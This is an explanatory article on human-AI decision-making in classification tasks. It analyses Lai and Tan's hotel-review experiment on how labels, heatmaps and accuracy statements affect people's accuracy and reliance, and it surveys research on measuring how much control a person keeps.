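# Accuracy and human control when people classify with AI help

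## How a person and a machine can share a classification decision

In a classification decision, a person or a machine assigns a case to one category from a fixed set. For example, a moderator decides whether a hotel review is genuine or deceptive, a radiologist decides whether a breast scan shows signs of cancer, and a judge decides whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Machine-learning systems, which learn statistical patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, can help with all of these decisions. The help can range from highlighting a few words to giving a complete answer. Stronger help can make people more accurate, but it can also reduce their control over the decision, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy people can gain while keeping control.

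Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to read a hotel review and say whether it was genuine or deceptive. The collection they used had 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 deceptive ones invented by paid online workers, so each review's origin determines its correct label. The wording alone is not enough to determine it because, as Lai and Tan point out, a cheat could copy an honest guest's review word for word, and the copy would be deceptive.

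The predicted label is the category the machine assigns. Lai and Tan used a linear classifier, which is simple enough to write out:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x records a word's occurrence in the review, each w is the weight that the classifier learned for that word from past reviews, and b is a constant. A score on one side of zero gives the label "deceptive", and a score on the other side gives "genuine". A label is usually more likely to be correct when the score is far from zero. The score can also be converted into a confidence, which is an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct for this particular review. The classifier correctly labelled 87% of the reviews held back from its training. A statement of this accuracy, unlike a confidence, is the same for every review, however easy or hard the review is to classify.

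An explanation is information about why the machine predicts a label. It can be a set of highlighted words, here the ten with the largest weights. In a linear classifier, these words are terms in the sum that produced the label, so they reflect how it reached its prediction. An explanation can also be a set of similar examples. Lai and Tan showed the genuine review and the deceptive review from the training data that most resembled the one in question. Language models can also write out their reasons, but even a fluent argument may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

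Any such arrangement can be judged on human performance and human agency. Human performance is how often the person's final decision is correct, with or without AI help. Human agency is how far the person's own judgement, rather than the machine's output, determines that decision. One can easily be high while the other is low. A person who copies the machine's label onto every review will be right 87% of the time but exercise no agency. Ignoring the machine preserves full agency, but accuracy on this task then falls to about chance.

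### From no help to full automation

Lai and Tan arrange the possible designs on a line from the person deciding alone to the machine deciding alone. For the hotel review, the designs are as follows.

1. No help: the person sees only the review.
2. An explanation without a label: the person sees highlighted words or similar reviews and has to work out what they point to. Lai and Tan hid whether a highlighted word counted towards "deceptive" or "genuine", since that would have given the label away.
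3. The label alone: a line of text tells the person that the machine predicts "deceptive".
4. The label with an explanation: the person sees the prediction and the words or examples behind it.
5. The label with an accuracy statement: the person sees the prediction and learns that the machine is right about 87% of the time.
6. Full automation: the machine's label stands and nobody reviews it.

In every design short of full automation, the person may ignore the machine, so on paper the decision stays human. But as designs move closer to full automation, priming increases, meaning that information is presented in a way that inclines the person towards the machine's label. The large increase comes from showing the label, because a design that only highlights words still leaves the person to decide which label fits.

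The explanation's place in this order is uncertain. An explanation might protect the person's agency by giving them something to check the label against, or it might just make the label look better founded and so push them further toward accepting it. Lai and Tan regard a label with an explanation as weaker priming than a label with an accuracy statement, which is plausible because an explanation concerns the specific review being classified. But they did not measure agency, only accuracy and the follow rate, which is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the machine's label.

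### More than one line

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew a line of this kind in 1978, some four decades before Lai and Tan. Their ten-level list runs from human control to computer autonomy and remains influential. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a one-dimensional list implies that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the level of automation on one axis and the level of human control on another, and asks designers to aim for high levels of both. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adopts the two axes and warns against high autonomy combined with low control. Its example is a trading program so fast that it could upset a market before any trader with the authority to stop it had time to react.

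Shneiderman's axes are rather abstract for someone building a review checker, who has more concrete things to adjust. The line from no help to full automation covers only the machine's influence on each case the person judges.

A designer can also restrict the answers the person may give. The machine produces a prediction set, which is a short list of candidate labels, and the person can choose freely from the list but can't pick any other label. This achieves little when there are only two categories, because the list either contains one label, which decides the case, or both, which rules nothing out. A list of four labels out of twenty removes most of the possible mistakes and still leaves the person a real choice.

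The designer can also change the share of cases that people see. Tripadvisor (2025) reports that in 2024 its automated checks passed 87.8% of submitted reviews and rejected 7.3%, leaving 4.9% for moderators to examine. Moderators handled 13.5% of all reviews in total, some of them after publication. A moderator at such a company might be free to decide each review they see but have no say in the millions they never see. The moderator is also somewhat primed, because a review's presence in the queue is already a hint that something is wrong with it.

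People can keep some control over the cases they do not see by deciding in advance which ones the machine may handle. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tests this approach in content moderation. People set rules that identify the kinds of content on which they consider the model trustworthy, and the model acts alone on that content. On a single scale of automation, this would look like full automation for some posts and no help for the rest, and the scale would not show that a person drew the boundary.

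### Reasons for keeping a person, and the case against

The law sometimes forbids leaving a decision to a machine, even one that labels cases more accurately than people do. Lai and Tan give the example of Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which ruled that a risk score should not determine whether an offender goes to prison. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the European Union's AI Act, treats oversight as a precondition for human intervention, and intervention as the difference between an AI-assisted decision and an AI-driven one.

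Accountability is a related reason. A person who loses a job or a loan may want somebody who can justify the decision and answer for it if it was wrong. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that when people and AI reach a decision through an exchange, it becomes hard to trace who contributed what. It also warns of systems that reduce people to "rubber-stampers". This limits the argument from accountability considerably, because someone who signs off without the time or information to disagree can be blamed for the decision but has hardly made it.

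In some decisions, the parties disagree about what a good answer would be. Accuracy requires a correct label. A hotel review has one, even if nobody can tell from the text what it is. Whether a defendant will reoffend also has an answer eventually, but how much risk justifies prison is a question of values that past cases can't settle. Turchi and colleagues contrast chess and weather forecasting, where the problem is fairly well defined, with the allocation of healthcare resources, where defining the problem is itself political. Many Americans seem to draw a similar line. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 74% of respondents to a Pew Research Center survey saw a role for AI in weather forecasting, while 60% opposed one in decisions about how to govern the country. Lai and Tan apply the point to deception, arguing that a government should not have the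 power to block "fake news" automatically.

The remaining reason concerns unusual cases. A figure such as 87% describes one classifier's accuracy on reviews much like those it was trained on, and future fakes may be different. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on real and machine-written product reviews and found that they were no better than people at telling them apart. The paper cites earlier work in which a specially trained detector performed well, and other work in which detection failed once the source of the fakes was unknown. People in the study were right only 50.8% of the time. They were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the language models too often classified reviews as real. A person is therefore a useful safeguard in such cases only if they have information the machine lacks, such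 as whether the reviewer ever bought the product.

On the opposing view, a person who adds errors needs justifying as much as a machine does. When there are only two possible labels, the accuracy of the final decisions exactly equals the machine's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person overturns a wrong label, minus the share in which the person overturns a right one. If the machine is 87% accurate, the person can correct 13 wrong labels in every hundred but can also overturn 87 right ones. Lai and Tan's best-assisted participants reached 74.6%, so they would misjudge about 254 reviews in a thousand, while the machine alone would misjudge 130. On balance they showed under-reliance, since they rejected more right labels than wrong ones. Over-reliance, which is accepting wrong labels, does not make a person less accurate than the machine, but it does make the person superfluous.

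Defenders of human involvement usually hope for complementary performance, in which person and machine together are more accurate than either alone. Turchi and colleagues call this synergy and report that studies demonstrating it are rare, although people do tend to be more accurate with AI help than without it. If that is the usual pattern, the argument from unusual cases is weak by itself, because people may not correct more of the machine's labels than they spoil. Arguments from legal duty and contested values do not depend on that count in the same way. Someone who makes them can admit that involving a person reduces accuracy and still consider it justified, though in a cancer clinic the additional errors harm patients.

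### Which decisions people would hand over

Public preference bears on which designs people will accept, though it doesn't prove that a design is right. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan surveyed about a thousand people in the United States, recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. They drew up 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis and jury duty to bedtime stories, and gave each participant one. Half the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Each then chose among no AI help, a human lead with AI assistance, an AI lead with human assistance, and full automation.

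Lubars and Tan expected four factors to shape the choice. Motivation is how much a person enjoys or values the task, and difficulty is the effort and skills it takes. Risk covers how likely failure is, how serious it would be, and the need for someone to be accountable. Trust covers whether the person believes the machine is capable and serves their interests, and how much they need to understand the reasons for its output.

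The most common answer was a human lead with AI assistance. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), none of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more. Cancer diagnosis averaged 2.0, judging a defendant's risk of reoffending 1.8 and jury duty 1.4, while scheduling a business meeting averaged 3.0. That no task reached 3.5 is a little less striking than it sounds, because each average rests on about five answers and at least three in five people would have had to choose full automation. Respondents also agreed very little with one another.

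Lubars and Tan found that how much of a task people were willing to delegate correlated most strongly with their belief in the machine's ability, at 0.52 among those who imagined the task as their own and 0.59 among the rest. None of the measures of risk correlated reliably with willingness to delegate. Neither did the need for an explanation, although people wanted explanations more for risky tasks.

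These answers predate today's language models, and newer surveys show more appetite for automating some tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers leaned towards having AI do 46.1% of the tasks. On 47.5% of tasks, they preferred more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. That comparison is weaker because Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need*. Some of the gap may reflect different beliefs about what AI can do rather than a wish for control.

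For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults in the spring and summer of 2026, giving each person nine everyday scenarios. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of their answers and none of it in 16.0%. The share wanting full delegation ranged from 10.0% for mental health and emotional support to 25.3% for communication. Greater trust in the AI was again associated with wanting more automation. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation can't be measured on a single scale, because people separate doing the work from having the final say. For example, one participant wanted an assistant to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for such a check, and people who wanted no AI at all were not shown the question.

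Most of those scenarios concern a person's own affairs. People resist AI more when it would be used to make decisions about others or about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, and 26% would do so for parole.

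Although trust and delegation are closely linked, most respondents to a survey in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wanted a human involved even if the machine was more accurate. If an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 3% of the 1,397 US adults surveyed would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% on both. The question did not specify whose reading would prevail if the two disagreed. Many respondents may also have assumed that a human and a better machine must together beat the machine alone, which research on complementary performance gives little reason to expect.

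## The hotel review experiment: labels, explanations and statements of accuracy

Lai and Tan measured how several designs affect people's decisions, whereas surveys record which designs people say they would accept. They gave separate groups different kinds of help with the same hotel reviews, then compared how often each group was right and how often it agreed with the machine. They concluded that there is a tradeoff between human performance and human agency, and that explanations may ease it. Other researchers have since reused the data and the task.

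### The reviews and the classifier

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, assembled the first half of the collection: 400 genuine and 400 deceptive reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels, all of them positive. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write the fakes. Workers were told to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a favourable fake review that sounded real. The researchers excluded reviews by first-time reviewers from the genuine set because these were more likely to be fake. The "deceptive" labels are certain because those reviews were written to order, but the "genuine" labels are only very probably correct. A later extension of the collection added the same number of negative reviews.

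Some words were good clues to whether a review was genuine. In a linear classifier that Ott and colleagues trained, "Chicago", "my", "luxury" and "husband" counted towards "deceptive", while "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" counted towards "genuine". People who have never stayed in a hotel seem to struggle to invent details of its rooms, so they write about their holiday or their spouse. The frequent use of "my" and "I" in deceptive reviews was surprising, because earlier research had associated lying with fewer such words. Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers were trying to sound credible by stressing that they had been there.

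Readers rarely find these clues on their own. Three student volunteers who judged 160 of the reviews were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the best did significantly better than chance. One student called fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive, although half were.

Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the full collection and kept the other 320 reviews for the experiment. The classifier was 87% accurate on those reviews, so it mislabeled about 42 of them.

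### What the participants saw

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with a record of approved work. Each condition had 80 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants practised on three reviews, learning the correct answer after each, and then judged 20 more. They earned a dollar, plus a bonus of two cents for each correct answer. Someone who copied all the machine's labels could expect a bonus of about 35 cents, and someone who guessed about 20 cents, so little of their pay depended on how well they used the help.

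The group without help saw a review and two buttons, "Genuine" and "Deceptive". Three groups saw an explanation but no label:

- Highlighted words: the ten words in the review with the largest weights, all in one colour.
- A heatmap: the same ten words in shades of blue, with the darkest shade for the largest weight.
- Similar examples: the closest genuine review and the closest deceptive one, each marked as what it was.

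Another group saw only the label, in a sentence such as "The machine predicts that the below review is deceptive." A further group also saw a statement that the machine had an accuracy of approximately 87%. The remaining three groups saw the label with similar examples, with the heatmap, or with a heatmap that shaded randomly chosen words.

Lai and Tan chose and shaded the words by the size of their weights alone, ignoring which label each word counted towards, to avoid giving the label away. If they had used a different colour for each label, readers could often have worked out the label by checking which colour was more common.

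But hiding the direction also removed much of what made the explanation useful. Someone who sees "bathroom" and "my" in the same blue learns that both words matter, but not that one suggests a genuine review and the other a deceptive one. Understanding why a word matters takes further interpretation. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used language models to suggest reasons, one being that fake reviews often rely on generic terms and prominent place or brand names. Few participants would have reached that idea from a shaded word. Even when the heatmap came with the label, people couldn't tell which shaded words supported the label and which counted against it.

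### How accurate people were

Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), includes the study and gives its full results. The last two columns show the follow rates for correct and incorrect labels separately.

| Help | Human accuracy | Follow rate | When the label was right | When the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| Similar examples | 54.4% | – | – | – |
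| Highlighted words | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and similar examples | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and accuracy statement | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Machine alone | 87.0% | – | – | – |

Explanations shown without a label helped only slightly. The improvement over no help was statistically significant for highlighted words (p = 0.006) and the heatmap (p < 0.001), but not for similar examples (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. Lai and Tan had expected the heatmap to work better than plain highlighting, and highlighted words to work better than examples, which take longer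 to read. The heatmap did not differ significantly from plain highlighting or examples.

Even the small gain from highlighting may be due in large part to the practice reviews. One of the three was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times. A participant noticed that "the review with the most "My's" and "I's" were deceptive" and reported trying to match that pattern. Lai and Tan accept that highlighting might not have helped without the practice, and they suggest tutorials, which they tested in a later study.

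Showing the label made a larger difference. Participants who saw only the label were right 61.9% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the heatmap, but well below the label's own accuracy of 87%. They followed the label 64.4% of the time. Random guesses would match it about half the time, which suggests that people gave the label little weight when it appeared alone.

Every addition to the label raised accuracy significantly (p < 0.001 in each case), but no group came close to the machine's accuracy. People reached 72.5% accuracy with the heatmap and 74.6% with the accuracy statement, which Lai and Tan describe as comparable.

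### Why the heatmap raised accuracy

A heatmap could make people more accurate by helping them to recognise which labels are wrong, or simply by making them follow the machine more often. The follow rates make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. Suppose that people follow the label at the same rate f whether it is right or wrong. They answer correctly when they follow a right label or reject a wrong one, so

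accuracy = 0.87f + 0.13(1 − f) = 0.13 + 0.74f

Every additional percentage point of following then adds 0.74 points of accuracy, even if nobody judges any review better than before. Adding the heatmap to the label raised the follow rate by 14.3 points, which on this formula should raise accuracy by 10.6 points. Accuracy did rise by 10.6 points, from 61.9% to 72.5%, so more frequent following accounts for the entire gain.

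The last two columns of the table show that people accepted right labels 14.3 percentage points more often with the heatmap, and wrong labels 14.1 points more often. In a thousand reviews, they would accept about 124 more right labels and 18 more wrong ones. The heatmap reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, and accuracy went up because the machine was usually right.

Lai and Tan are more optimistic. They infer that people can recognise the machine's mistakes to some extent, because people followed right labels more often than wrong ones in all five conditions with a label. But the difference was significant in only two of them, the accuracy statement and, oddly, the random heatmap. With the real heatmap it was 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.1 points with the label alone. Each group made only about 210 judgements on wrong labels, so these estimates are rough, but they show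 no sign that the real heatmap helped people catch errors.

The accuracy statement did better on this count, with a difference of 11.3 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the data and found a similar contrast. People in the two conditions lost about the same amount of accuracy by following the machine too rarely overall, but those who saw the accuracy statement lost less by choosing the wrong reviews on which to follow it. The paper suggests that the statement, unlike a heatmap, told people how labels relate to the truth. That can't be the whole explanation, because the statement was the same for every review and so couldn't show which labels were doubtful. People who knew that the machine was usually right may have overruled it only when they had a strong reason, but the experiment did not test this.

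The results of an exit survey fit the view that people were accepting labels they could not check. Participants estimated how many of the 20 reviews they had judged correctly, choosing from bands of about five. Those who saw the label and the heatmap had become more accurate, but 51.2% of them chose too low a band, compared with 40.0% of those who saw only the label.

The same survey asked people whether the hints had influenced their decisions. In the group with the label and the heatmap, those who said yes were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the others. Lai and Tan present this as a difference between people who found the hints useful and people who didn't. But the hints included the label, which was 87% accurate, so anyone who let it influence them would tend to score higher. Among people who saw the heatmap without a label, those who said yes were slightly less accurate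 than the rest (56.6% against 58.2%).

### Random highlights

Lai and Tan included the random heatmap to test whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. It shaded as many words as the real one, but the words were unrelated to the classifier's reasons. It still raised the follow rate significantly, from 64.4% to 73.4%. The real heatmap raised it to 78.7%, significantly more than the random one (p < 0.001).

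Random shading increased how often people followed the AI by 9.0 points, compared with 14.3 for the real heatmap, and increased their accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 10.6. People shown random shading were about as accurate as those shown similar examples, although the examples came from a real comparison with the training data.

Lai and Tan think the remaining difference between real and random highlights shows that people can draw useful information from the weights. The difference does show that the choice of shaded words matters. However, words such as "luxury" and "my" may look more like reasons than random words do, and so make any label more convincing, including a wrong one. This explanation fits the follow rates better, because the real heatmap increased acceptance of right and wrong labels by nearly the same amount.

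### False statements of accuracy

In other conditions, Lai and Tan kept the machine's labels unchanged but understated its accuracy, to see whether people would follow it less if they believed it was worse. They do not recommend understating accuracy in practice, since the statements are untrue. For two of the false figures, they also tested a version that restated the percentage as a count. The 50% version, for instance, added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times".

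| Stated accuracy | Human accuracy | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| 87% (true) | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 70% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 60% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| 60%, restated as a count | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| 50%, restated as a count | 65.1% | 66.8% |

Participants followed the machine only slightly less when its stated accuracy fell from 87% to 50%, even though 50% accuracy on a choice between two labels is no better than a coin toss. People who read the 50% figure still followed the machine in 74.5% of cases, ten percentage points more than people who had no information about its accuracy.

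Restating 50% as "5 out of 10 times" lowered the follow rate by 7.7 points, to a level not significantly different from the rate with no statement of accuracy. Lai and Tan connect this with earlier research in which ordinary people, and even doctors, struggled to interpret numbers and understood counts better than percentages. At 60%, the same change lowered the follow rate by only 2.6 points. Rewording seems to have helped mainly where people who understood the figure had no reason to follow the machine.

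Some of this behaviour is sensible. A participant who is right 51% of the time loses almost no accuracy by copying random labels, and one who is told that the machine is right 60% of the time should copy it on every review they feel unsure about. But participants who were told that the labels were worthless accepted them more often than the group that saw no statement, which is hard to justify. The practice reviews can't easily explain this difference, because both groups saw the machine's labels there and then learned the correct answers.

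An accuracy statement that a designer adds to encourage caution could do the opposite. If a company discloses that its system's accuracy is mediocre, its moderators might defer to the system more than they did before.

### The argument for a tradeoff

Lai and Tan's first conclusion is that human performance and human agency conflict. Explanations without a label left the decision to the person but raised accuracy by at most 6.5 points. Large gains came only when people saw the label, which also causes most of the priming.

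Explanations may ease the conflict between accuracy and human control. People were nearly as accurate when the machine's label came with a heatmap as when it came with a statement of the machine's accuracy. Lai and Tan regard the heatmap as weaker priming because people aren't told that the machine performs well, so they suggest that it may leave people more agency.

The evidence for the first part is good, at least on this task, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. If a heatmap primes people less than an accuracy statement does, we would expect people with the heatmap to follow the machine less, but the follow rates were 78.7% and 79.6%. By that measure, people with the heatmap deferred about as much, and they were slightly less accurate.

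A defender could reply that the follow rate doesn't show how people reach their answers. One person might read the highlighted words, think about them and agree with the label, while another accepts the label without reading the review. Their follow rates would be the same, though the first person used more judgement. Completion times offer slight support for this reply. Participants with the accuracy statement finished fastest, in 8.3 minutes on average, compared with about 11 minutes across the nine main conditions, so they may have read less carefully. The study had no separate measure of agency to settle the matter. Its participants also saw the review and the help together. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later experiment on the same task, had people commit to an answer before seeing the label and highlights.

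Even so, the reply holds only if the heatmap gave people something to think about. The heatmap did not show which words supported the label, and random shading had most of the same effect. An explanation that showed which label each word supported might be better evidence for the argument, but these results can't establish that.

### How far the results apply

Lai and Tan acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, but consider them a better stand-in for ordinary decision-makers than machine-learning experts would be. The participants had only three practice reviews and only a few cents at stake. A professional moderator would have more experience, could look at the reviewer's account history, and would not normally find that exactly half the reviews were fake.

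A more serious limit is that people started at chance, far behind the machine. Their own judgement was of almost no use in this task, so nearly anything that made them follow the label more would improve their accuracy. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which reanalyses the experiment, calls the design poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Later experiments used tasks on which people and the machine were about equally accurate.

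*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this starting point matters. The researchers used existing data, including the hotel reviews, to simulate an arrangement in which a person and a machine judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides between them, also without having seen the machine's answer. In all ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than showing people the machine's answer. But it was less accurate than three of the hotel-review conditions that combined a label with an explanation.

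The reason is that the second person was hardly better than a coin toss. If the judgements are independent, the final answer is correct when the first person and the machine are both right, or when one of them is right and the second person agrees. With people at 51.1% and the machine at 87%, this gives

(0.511 × 0.87) + (0.511 × 0.13 × 0.511) + (0.489 × 0.87 × 0.511) ≈ 0.70

People who saw the label and the heatmap reached 72.5% accuracy. Keeping human judgement independent therefore does little for accuracy when that judgement is close to guessing. Berger and colleagues found that it helped on tasks where people had real skill, such as diagnosing skin cancer.

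The classifier's 87% accuracy may also overstate how well it detects fake reviews. Different groups of people wrote the fake and the genuine reviews, so a classifier may partly learn to tell the groups apart. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that models trained for the task did notably worse on a collection without this flaw. On a real website, where honest and dishonest reviewers may write much more alike, the classifier's advantage over people could be smaller.

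The 87% figure no longer reflects what machines can do on these reviews. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, trained six language models on the same collection, and their scores ranged from 88.8% to 92.5%. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of cases of each kind that it finds. On a balanced collection, they are usually close to accuracy. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model with no special training for the task, scored 59.6%, rising to 72.1% when the researchers gave it four similar reviews with their correct labels.

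Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a comparable weakness in small general-purpose models. When asked directly, the models judged the reviews with accuracy close to chance, although a simple classifier using their internal states could separate genuine from deceptive reviews well. The final versions of the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, but length and detail do not indicate truthfulness in this collection. These versions also ignored the words "I" and "my", the best single clue.

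People would have more reason to follow a more accurate classifier. At 92% accuracy, each additional percentage point of indiscriminate following would raise human accuracy by 0.84 points instead of 0.74. A more accurate classifier might also be harder to explain. Newer language models have no simple sum of word weights from which to pick the highlights, and Lai and Tan expected people to find explanations of more complex models even harder to interpret.

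## How to measure how much control the person keeps

Lai and Tan did not measure agency. They inferred it from the design, assuming that people keep less of it as they see more of the machine's output. We can't use that assumption to determine whether a heatmap leaves people more control than an accuracy statement does, because it presupposes the answer.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use machine advice. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of people's decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but the review notes that researchers rarely measure a loss of agency.

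Control is hard to measure partly because the word can mean several things. A moderator may have formal authority to decide, actual influence on the outcome, the ability to catch the machine's errors, or only a feeling of being in control. A design can strengthen one of these while weakening another, so each needs its own measure.

### Authority to decide

Formal authority to override a label is the easiest kind of control to establish, because an organisation's rules and software determine who has it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines a "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override the machine's recommendations. An auditor could also check whether an override needs a supervisor's approval or takes longer than agreeing.

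But people can have authority and not use it. Every participant in the hotel experiment could overrule every label, so by this measure they all had full control, whether their group followed 64% of the labels or 80%. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which concerns assistants that act for their users, similarly argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use the AI's output does not by itself establish control over the resulting action.

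The override rate is only a partial measure of how much control a person keeps. A moderator who overrides 2% of labels may be approving the rest without checking them, or may be carefully checking a machine that is right 98% of the time.

### Influence on the answer

To find out whether the AI's label changed someone's answer, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. They usually ask twice, once before the person sees the label and once after, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The switch fraction is the share of first answers that people change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study with more stages to separate the effect of the label from any further effect of its explanation.

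The follow rate is a poor substitute because it includes agreement by coincidence. If someone already thinks a review is deceptive and the label says so too, they count as following the machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance using disagreements only:

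reliance = probability that the final answer matches the label, given that the person's own answer differs from it

Lai and Tan also call the follow rate "trust", but Schoeffer and colleagues reject this usage. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour like following, and someone short of time may follow a machine they distrust.

Asking people for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't begin with an unaided judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* found some evidence of such a change when it reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the machine's prediction came closer to the ideal overall level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to rely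 on it. A two-step experiment may therefore give a wrong estimate of how much a label influences people who see it from the start.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses information theory, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another, to estimate the average person's unique contribution to past outcomes. The method assumes that the process is statistically stable over time, which is doubtful while people are still learning when to trust the machine. It also counts contributions that involve no thought, such as when someone ignores the machine's label and tosses a coin.

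Researchers disagree about what to call it when a person switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct label. Raees and Papangelis report that some call this "appropriate reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance". The second name has some merit in a study of agency, because the machine determined the answer, even though the answer improved.

### Catching the machine's errors

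A person who can catch errors will follow right labels more often than wrong ones. Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the follow rate on correct labels and w the follow rate on wrong labels. When there are only two categories,

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − w)

follow rate = ac + (1 − a)w

The equations differ only in the wrong labels: rejecting one counts towards accuracy, and accepting one counts towards the follow rate. Solving the pair gives c and w for any study that reports the machine's accuracy, the person's accuracy and the overall follow rate:

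c = (accuracy + follow rate − (1 − a)) / 2a

w = (follow rate − accuracy + (1 − a)) / 2(1 − a)

When people see the AI's label with a heatmap, the AI is right 87% of the time (a = 0.87), people are right 72.5% of the time, and they follow the AI 78.7% of the time. These figures imply that people follow the AI about 79% of the time when it is right (c) and about 74% of the time when it is wrong (w), in line with the separate rates in Lai's thesis.

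The equations also show how much it is worth to tell right labels from wrong ones. With a at 0.87, they combine into

accuracy = 0.13 + 0.74 × follow rate + 0.23 × (c − w)

Increasing the difference between c and w by one percentage point adds only 0.23 points of accuracy, while following the machine one point more often adds 0.74. The machine makes so few errors that deferring to it more raises accuracy more than being more discerning about when to follow it. Someone who looks only at accuracy could easily mistake deference for skill.

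The overall follow rate doesn't show the difference either. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a machine that is right in two-thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two-thirds of cases. The person will always be right if they reject only the wrong recommendations, but right only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones. By the same reasoning, the heatmap group's follow rate of 78.7% was compatible with any accuracy from 65.7% to 91.7%.

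Both rates together still don't settle when people follow advice too often, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several possible criteria. Reliance might be excessive if people accept advice more often than the machine is right, or if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The heatmap group met neither criterion, yet it accepted about three-quarters of the wrong labels. Another criterion compares how often wrong advice leads people to change a right answer with how often right advice leads them to correct a wrong one, which requires knowing what they would have answered alone.

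Two-step experiments supply that information. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out two measures that ten and nine of the reviewed experiments used:

relative AI reliance = switches to a correct label ÷ cases in which the first answer was wrong and the label was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ cases in which the first answer was right and the label was wrong

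A person with good judgement scores high on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always switches to the AI's label scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

These measures leave out every case in which the first answer matches the label, including those where both are wrong and the label may reassure the person and discourage a second look. Cases with a right first answer and a wrong label can also be scarce. If a person is right 51.1% of the time, the machine is right 87% of the time and their errors are unrelated, only about one review in 15 is such a case. A participant who judges 20 reviews would see one or two.

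Experimenters can show people more errors, but this makes the machine look worse than it is. Jakubik and colleagues tested a loan adviser that was 85% accurate on past data, but gave their 121 participants 12 applications, four of them with wrong recommendations. In this pilot study, people who also saw the predicted financial outcome of each choice tended to follow the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. It is uncertain whether they would have done so with a machine that erred less. Measuring c and w is even harder outside experiments, because the correct answer may be known only years later, or never.

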